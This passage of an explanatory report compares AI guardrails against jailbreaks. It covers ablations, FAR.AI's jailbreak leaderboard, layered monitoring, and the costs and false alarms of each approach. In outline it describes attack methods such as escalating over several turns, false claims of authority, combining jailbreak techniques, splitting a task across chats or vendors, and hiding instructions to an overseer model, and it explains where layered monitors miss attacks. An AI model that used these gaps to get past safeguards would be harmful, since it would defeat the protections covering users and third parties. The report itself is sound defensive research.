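The two "style" systems each reduce the whole conversation to one risk score. THRD gives recent turns more weight, while TCA reassesses the entire conversation every turn. Neither did better than Granite Guardian, a guard model that checks messages and replies separately. Guida and colleagues wrote their own versions of both from published descriptions, chose the thresholds by hand and left out part of THRD, so the originals might do better. TCA also did poorly in the test by Gong and colleagues, but again the testers had developed a competing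 system.

Each set has only 50 conversations, so some differences are due to chance. ActorAttack's success rate is 30% without Llama Guard 3 and 36% with it, a difference of only three conversations. On human attacks, the Cognitive Firewall's lead over the two whole-conversation scores is statistically significant, but its lead over Granite Guardian, 14% compared with 26%, isn't.

The researchers also removed one check at a time, which gives a better idea of where the improvement comes from.

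| Version | ActorAttack succeeded | Human attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All four checks | 2% | 14% |
| Without the check for gradual movement towards harm | 4% | 16% |
| Without the check on the reply | 16% | 32% |

The check on the reply prevented more harmful output than the check on the course of the conversation. Without the reply check, the system performed roughly as well as Granite Guardian. The conversation check was still useful because it stopped many attacks earlier, and it was the first to flag 27 of the 43 human attacks that the system blocked. Without it, however, the other checks or the model's own refusals would have prevented most of the harm.

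The refusal rate of 8% doesn't include false alarms from the conversation check. That check never runs on a user's first message, because there is no history to examine, and all 120 harmless test items were single messages. Guida and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often the system interrupts harmless conversations. This could be a serious problem for the staff assistant. An employee preparing to ask for a raise might ask how the company sets salaries, then what the pay range is for his department, and finally what someone with his experience could expect. His questions would get steadily more specific about pay, as an attacker's would.

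With its check for claimed roles, the system blocked 12 of 16 attacks that relied on false authority in a small separate test, compared with nine for Granite Guardian and one for Llama Guard 3. It often let invented credentials through by design, because a nurse who asks about a dose usually can't prove her profession in a chat, and blocking everyone in her position would make the assistant much less useful.

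The other results also need independent confirmation. Guida and colleagues developed the instructions for the four checks using some of the test conversations, although success rates were similar on conversations they had set aside. The model that judged whether replies were harmful belongs to the same Qwen family as the overseer, so the two may make the same mistakes. The researchers also did not test whether an attacker could hide instructions to the overseer in the conversation. One model performs all four checks, so a single successful instruction might disable them all.

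### Commercial safeguards in an outside test

The strongest evidence that safeguards can withstand a determined search for jailbreaks comes from FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that tests AI security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks.

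According to FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), its researchers collected more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area.

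| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. Random combinations produced only 63 of the universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini, even though there were twice as many random attacks as guided ones. Neither method found any universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

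Finding nothing in 1,500 attempts puts a limit on how common successful attacks can be. If a share p of all such combinations worked, and the attempts were independent, the chance of missing every one would be

(1 − p)<sup>1500</sup>

At p = 0.2%, this is about 5%. So if the tested attacks were a fair sample, it's unlikely that more than about one in 500 attacks would work. But a skilled attacker can build on a partial success or invent a technique that isn't on FAR.AI's list, so his attacks aren't a random sample. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure.

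The zeros count universal jailbreaks, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates of X-Teaming or Crescendo. An attack that worked on half of all requests in an area would not count as a universal jailbreak, but the other studies would record it as a 50% success rate. FAR.AI's press release also gives no separate result for multi-turn attacks, so the two models might do worse in a long conversation.

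The test also doesn't isolate learned classifiers. FAR.AI attacked complete systems, which can resist attacks because of the model's training as well as the guardrails around it. The result shows that some combination of safeguards can stop attacks that easily defeat other leading models, but the developer of the staff assistant can't tell from it which part to copy. FAR.AI also tested the areas it considers most dangerous, and a safeguard against weapons advice won't necessarily block an attempt to find out a colleague's salary.

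The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute also finds that safeguards are improving but vulnerabilities remain. A tracker run by the AI safety company Gray Swan compares models across 17 tests. Its results showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Sustained pressure could mean longer conversations, more attempts or both, but either would favour a patient attacker over one who sends a single prompt.

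### Tasks spread over several conversations

Even a guard model that interpreted every word of a conversation correctly would sometimes lack the fact that makes it harmful. Suppose the employee asks for the average salary of all designers and then for the average in Boston. The employee knows that Daniel Reed is the only designer outside Boston, but the transcript doesn't mention this, and a guard model would need access to the staff list to work it out.

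TurnGate, which Guida and colleagues describe but did not test, is a learned monitor that tries to find the exact turn at which harm becomes possible. It uses the conversation history and the reply the model is about to give. In the Reed example, it should allow the first average and block the second. It might manage that if it has the staff list and both questions, but not if the second question comes in a new chat.

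Giving the guard model a record of each employee's earlier questions would help, but the record would grow with every conversation, so the guard model would soon need a summary. A summary that kept only suspicious messages would leave out both questions about averages. The company would also have to store employees' questions for longer, including those about illness, pay and complaints.

To catch two employees who ask one question each, the guardrail would have to compare the records of different people. A company with 1,000 employees has

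1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

possible pairs. If the guardrail wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, it would still accuse about 500 pairs of working together. A public chatbot has far more users, and one person may have several accounts. The developer could reduce the number of comparisons by looking only at people who asked about the same small group, but the guardrail would then need to know in advance which groups are sensitive.

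An attacker can also split a task between models from different companies. FAR.AI warns that if one model refuses a request, the user can take it to another with weaker safeguards. An attacker might use a well-protected model for the parts that look harmless and a poorly protected one for the rest. The first company's guardrail would then receive only ordinary questions, and no improvement to its classifier would reveal what the user had asked elsewhere.

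## What does each kind cost, and how can they be combined?

Fixed rules add almost no delay, use hardly any memory and take minutes to change. Learned classifiers cost more to run and maintain, but they can classify wording that nobody listed in advance. A developer can therefore use rules for checks that can be specified exactly, classifiers for the rest, and human review as a last resort.

### Delay and memory

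Wang and colleagues measured how much each guardrail in their survey delayed the reply to a harmless prompt. The perplexity filter, Llama Guard and Prompt Guard added almost no delay. The same was true of SelfDefend, a second language model that checks the prompt while the protected model writes its reply. Most of the others added no more than half a second, and GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff were the slowest. A guard model always added more delay when checking replies than when checking prompts, because it had to wait for the finished reply. During attacks, some prompt checks shortened the response time because the protected model didn't have to answer blocked prompts.

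The only rule-based guardrail the survey tested was SmoothLLM. It needs no extra graphics memory, but it has the model answer several scrambled copies of each prompt, so its delay doesn't show how long simple rules such as word lists take. Corll says a firewall in front of a language model has to decide in less than a millisecond, and that using a language model as a classifier would add 100 to 500 milliseconds. He gives no measurements for either figure.

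*RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed newer guard models on batches of eight texts. The last column of the table shows each model's F1 for recognising harmful requests, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Guard model | Time per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 29 ms | 68.8% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 62 ms | 65.5% |
| WildGuard | 74 ms | 77.8% |
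| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, looser setting | 64 ms | 83.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 792 ms | 81.0% |
| RealGuard, 8 billion | 57 ms | 82.8% |

GuardReasoner is slow because it writes about 285 tokens per text, most of them reasoning, while Llama Guard 3 writes about three. Liu and colleagues' RealGuard reasons in internal numbers instead of words. Qwen3Guard was more accurate than the slowest model and took about a twelfth of the time.

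Smaller classifiers are faster still. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2 takes about 9 milliseconds and uses 1 to 2 gigabytes of memory on an H100 graphics processor. It also lists GuardReasoner at 26 to 36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time Liu and colleagues measured. The lower figure comes from GuardReasoner's developers and may be an average over many texts processed together, in which case each user could wait longer than it suggests. Delays from different tests are therefore hard to compare.

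A model's weights usually take two bytes of memory per parameter, so a guard model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes before it reads any text. GuardReasoner's reported maximum memory use is 78 gigabytes, probably because the software reserves most of the processor's memory to handle many texts at once. A list of a few thousand words takes less than a megabyte.

A guardrail in a live product may have little time to run. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for AI agents, set a limit of 100 milliseconds. Models accessed over the internet could not consistently meet it. Some smaller self-hosted models rejected attacks about as well as larger ones, but blocked far more legitimate requests.

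### False alarms in a long conversation

Guardrails that raise few false alarms may also catch few attacks. In the survey, the perplexity filter raised the fewest false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful, but it let 95.8% of attacks through. One version of SelfDefend caught many more attacks but flagged 22.1% of those harmless prompts. On ordinary prompts, Gradient Cuff had the highest false positive rate, at 8.3%.

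Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by a score that gives equal weight to attack success, attack pass rate, delay, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard ranks first, although it let through 99.5% of the ActorAttack queries and every X-Teaming attack. A developer worried about multi-turn attacks should ignore that ranking and look at the results for each measure.

Even a low false positive rate adds up over a conversation. If a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it would interrupt 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%, of harmless 20-message conversations. If it also checks the 20 replies and wrongly flags them at the same rate, the figure rises to 33%.

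Real errors tend to cluster. The guardrail would interrupt 1% of 20-message conversations if all the errors fell in the same few conversations, and 20% if no conversation had more than one error, so the true figure lies between the two. If errors were independent, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.05% per message to interrupt no more than 1% of such conversations.

### When attacks are rare

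If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, only about 7% of the flags from Corll's conversation score would be real attacks. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 91 of the 100 attacks (0.908 × 100) and about 1,199 of the 99,900 harmless conversations (0.012 × 99,900). A guardrail that ended every flagged conversation would turn away 13 ordinary users for each attacker. At five minutes per flag, a human reviewer would need about 107 hours.

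### Explanation, upkeep and updates

A rule can report the text that matched, but a guard model has to write an explanation, which takes time. ThinkGuard, another model in the tests by Liu and colleagues, gives its verdict in 38 milliseconds and then takes about 1.5 seconds to explain it. The explanation cannot have improved the verdict because it comes afterwards. RealGuard explains a decision only on request, in about a quarter of a second. A language model acting as judge accepted up to 87.7% of these explanations, but a plausible explanation may not describe what caused the verdict.

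Rules are also quicker to change. The developer of the staff assistant can add a phrase in minutes. Before adding it, they can search old messages to see exactly which ones the new rule would have blocked. The effort goes into thinking of new wordings and keeping track of exceptions.

To update a learned classifier, the developer has to collect new examples, train the model, choose a threshold and test it again. A language model can write many of the examples, as it did for Peng and colleagues, but the developer still has to do the other steps. A general-purpose model that follows a written policy is easier to update, because the developer can just edit the policy. However, changing one sentence may alter verdicts on unrelated messages, so the developer should repeat the whole test.

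### Jobs that suit exact rules

A fixed rule works best when someone can write down precisely what is forbidden or allowed:

- Identity numbers have a known number of digits and sometimes fixed separators.
- Access keys, the passwords that programs use to reach other services, often begin with a fixed series of characters. A company can also search for the exact keys it has issued.
- A planted marker is a random string, such as "heron-4418-K7", that the developer hides in a confidential document. If it appears in a reply, the model is almost certainly copying from that document.
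- An output format can be a rule too. If a payroll program expects a date and an amount, the guardrail can reject everything else.
- A list of permitted tools or e-mail recipients blocks anything that is not on it.

The first three rules look for forbidden text, so they prevent accidents better than deliberate leaks. An employee could get around them by asking the assistant to spell an access key backwards or to summarise the confidential document without the marker. The last two rules define what is allowed, so rewording doesn't help against them. For example, an outsider's address is not on the list, however the employee words the request.

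Lists of this kind can cover an agent's actions as well as its words. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) takes apart and tests BARBICAN, a gateway that compares each outgoing tool call with a registered description of what such a call may contain.

### Why a permission check holds

Suppose the payroll system decides for itself who may read a salary. Its rule is a function

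allowed(u, a, r)

where u is the employee who has logged in, a is the action and r is the record. The conversation is not one of the inputs, so nothing in it can change the result. An employee might spend 50 messages convincing the assistant that he is Maria Lopez's manager. The assistant may then request her record, but the payroll system finds his own name in the login data and refuses.

This protection has three conditions. The login system has to supply u, because if the model fills in the name, a user can persuade it to fill in another one. Every route to the data has to pass through the check. The permissions also have to be narrow enough, because if employees may see averages for any group, they can still work out Daniel Reed's salary with two questions.

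An attacker can also misuse permissions that a user rightly has. A hidden instruction in a document might make the assistant fetch the user's own salary record, which the payroll system allows, and e-mail it to a stranger. A list of permitted recipients would stop the e-mail.

Judging content is different because whether a text is harmful depends on its meaning and often on what came before. The check therefore has to take the conversation as input, and the attacker writes half of it. Nobody can list every harmful reply the way a company can list who may read each record. Even the list of recipients has this limit, because the same outside address can be acceptable for one draft and forbidden for another, as in the marketing task by Cong and colleagues.

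### Five layers for the staff assistant

Many systems check everything with a method that uses little compute, then check whatever looks doubtful with one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 program for finding objects in images, whose first layer used little compute and discarded most of the material that contained no object. For the staff assistant, the checks could run in this order.

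1. **Exact rules and permission checks** apply to every message, reply and tool call. They protect salary records and identity numbers at almost no cost.
2. **A cheap classifier** scores every message and reply. It catches rewordings that the rules miss. It could be a small model such as Prompt Guard 2, or a probe, which reads the protected model's internal numbers.
3. **A conversation-level check** reads the full transcript of flagged conversations. It can work out who "the second person on your list" is, and it can clear people whose questions only sounded suspicious.
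4. **A session limit** ends the chat after several confirmed flags, which makes repeated tries more expensive for the attacker.
5. **A human reviewer** decides the remaining cases and can use facts that are not in the transcript, for example by asking the personnel department whether someone really is checking the payroll.

Review can also continue after a chat ends. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI lists later account monitoring among the defences developers now use. Such monitoring comes too late to prevent the first harmful reply, but it may find someone who splits a task between several chats.

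The third layer does most to reduce false alarms. Corll's score would flag 91 attacks and 1,199 harmless conversations. If the conversation-level check confirmed 90% of those attacks but only 5% of the harmless conversations, about 82 attacks and 60 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 7% to 58%, and the reviewer's work would fall from 107 hours to 12, but nine more attacks would be missed.

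Combining the two checks helps much less if they make the same mistakes. If the second check confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 600 would remain and precision would be only 12%. This could easily happen if both had learned from the same examples that any mention of a bonus is suspicious.

### Paying for the layers

*Escalate or Close* (2026), which studies attacks on websites rather than chatbots, estimates costs for a service with ten million short requests a day. Running a fast model on every request would cost about $93,000 a year, and running a more expensive one would cost $614,000.

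If the first check costs c<sub>1</sub> per request, the second costs c<sub>2</sub>, and the first forwards a share b of requests, the average cost is

c<sub>1</sub> + b × c<sub>2</sub>

The fast model in the study costs about $0.000025 per request. If it forwards 5% of requests to a second layer, that layer becomes the larger expense once each of its checks costs more than $0.0005, or 20 times as much as a check by the fast model. At $3 per case, human review of only one request in 10,000 would still cost twelve times as much as running the fast model on all 10,000.

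### What the first layer never forwards

A later layer cannot catch an attack it never receives. If the first layer forwards a share r<sub>1</sub> of attacks and the second catches a share r<sub>2</sub> of those, the system catches r<sub>1</sub> × r<sub>2</sub> of all attacks, which is at most r<sub>1</sub>.

*Escalate or Close* shows how large this loss can be. The researchers put several low-compute filters in front of the fast model and let each forward the most suspicious 20% of traffic. They then tested kinds of attack absent from the training data. One kind tries to reach files outside a website's public folder. The fast model alone caught 99% of those attacks. The system caught 19% with a simple learned filter in front and 97% with a hand-written rule set. The rules may have done better because nobody had fitted them to other kinds of attack.

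The same rule set gave a score of zero to 80% of attempts to get around a login, the same score it gave most harmless traffic. The system caught only 29% of all such attempts, and a better second model would have made little difference.

The staff assistant's five layers have this weakness too. Both questions about average salaries look harmless, so the lightweight classifier would not flag them and the conversation-level check would never run on them. The developer should also forward conversations to that check based on other triggers, such as a reply with a pay statistic about fewer than ten people or an action that can't be undone. Forwarding a random sample of conversations that no layer flagged would also help the developer estimate how many attacks the lightweight classifier misses.

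If every layer instead checks everything and any of them can block, the gain from combining them depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Two layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their mistakes were independent, but 20% if they missed the same attacks. Layers that work in different ways are likely to share fewer mistakes, as they did in the Gandalf game.

A layer's effect also depends on how the system treats its verdict. BARBICAN sends borderline inputs to a small classifier, but blocks by default whatever remains unresolved. Of 7,453 borderline inputs in one test, the classifier labeled 1,342 harmless, and the gateway still blocked all but 12 of those. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, whose group built BARBICAN, found that a "harmless" verdict could release at most 152 inputs, all of them attacks. Replacing the classifier with a much stronger one therefore changed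 almost nothing. The protection came from blocking by default, which also caused false alarms that no improvement to the classifier could remove.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with its tests of four leading models. Under the standard, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), developers should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily found version of certain jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons.

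The Standard covers 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Of these, 23 are ways to present the harmful request, 21 are additions such as a false claim of authority, 17 convert the text into another form, and 6 are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Developers may choose their own defences, as long as the attacks don't work reliably.

Timm and colleagues also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal numbers, training it to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of attacks. They want independent input and output filters that handle common encodings and use the conversation history, but they advise against relying on text filters alone.

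A model that fails the Standard is open to attacks that competitors already block, but one that meets it may still do badly in long conversations. Version 1.0 leaves out every attack that adapts to the model's replies, and its six follow-up messages are fixed in advance. Meeting the Standard is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist X-Teaming or a patient human attacker. FAR.AI plans to add adaptive attacks later. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could already require the Standard when they buy AI systems.

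### How to test a guardrail

There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. A developer with a smaller system can start with four kinds of evidence.

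The first is a set of whole conversations, which the developer plays through the guardrail turn by turn. Attacks and harmless conversations should have similar lengths and subjects, so that a guardrail can't score well by counting messages. The developer should also record the turn at which the guardrail intervenes, because an attack has still succeeded if the guardrail ends the chat one turn after the assistant has revealed Reed's salary.

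Prepared conversations stay the same after a refusal, so the developer also needs testers who can change their approach. They should know the rules, read the replies and be free to start new chats. Their results mean little unless the developer also records how much time and how many tries they had. It helps to give them a goal that the developer can check against the company's records, such as finding out one fictional employee's pay, because then nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful.

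The harmless conversations used to test a guardrail should come from the service itself. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) warns that guard models used without further training are unreliable across tasks, so a supplier's false positive rate may not apply to that service. To be 95% confident that a guardrail interrupts fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations, the developer would have to test it on about 3,000 without a single false alarm. The sample should include difficult cases, such as conversations in which an employee asks increasingly specific questions before a pay review.

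Finally, the developer should measure each layer separately. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined 19 layered defences, 16 of which had been measured by removing or isolating their parts. The result of switching a layer off depends on what happens to the inputs it would have checked. In BARBICAN, switching off the same classifier changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the researchers did it. They recommend also leaving the layer in place and forcing it to allow every input, then to block every input. If the outcomes are nearly the same, the layer has almost no influence, however accurate it is.

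If a language model grades the results, people should check a sample of its verdicts. Timm and colleagues compared their automated graders with human labels on 600 attempts. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would appear to work on about 69%, which is below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.
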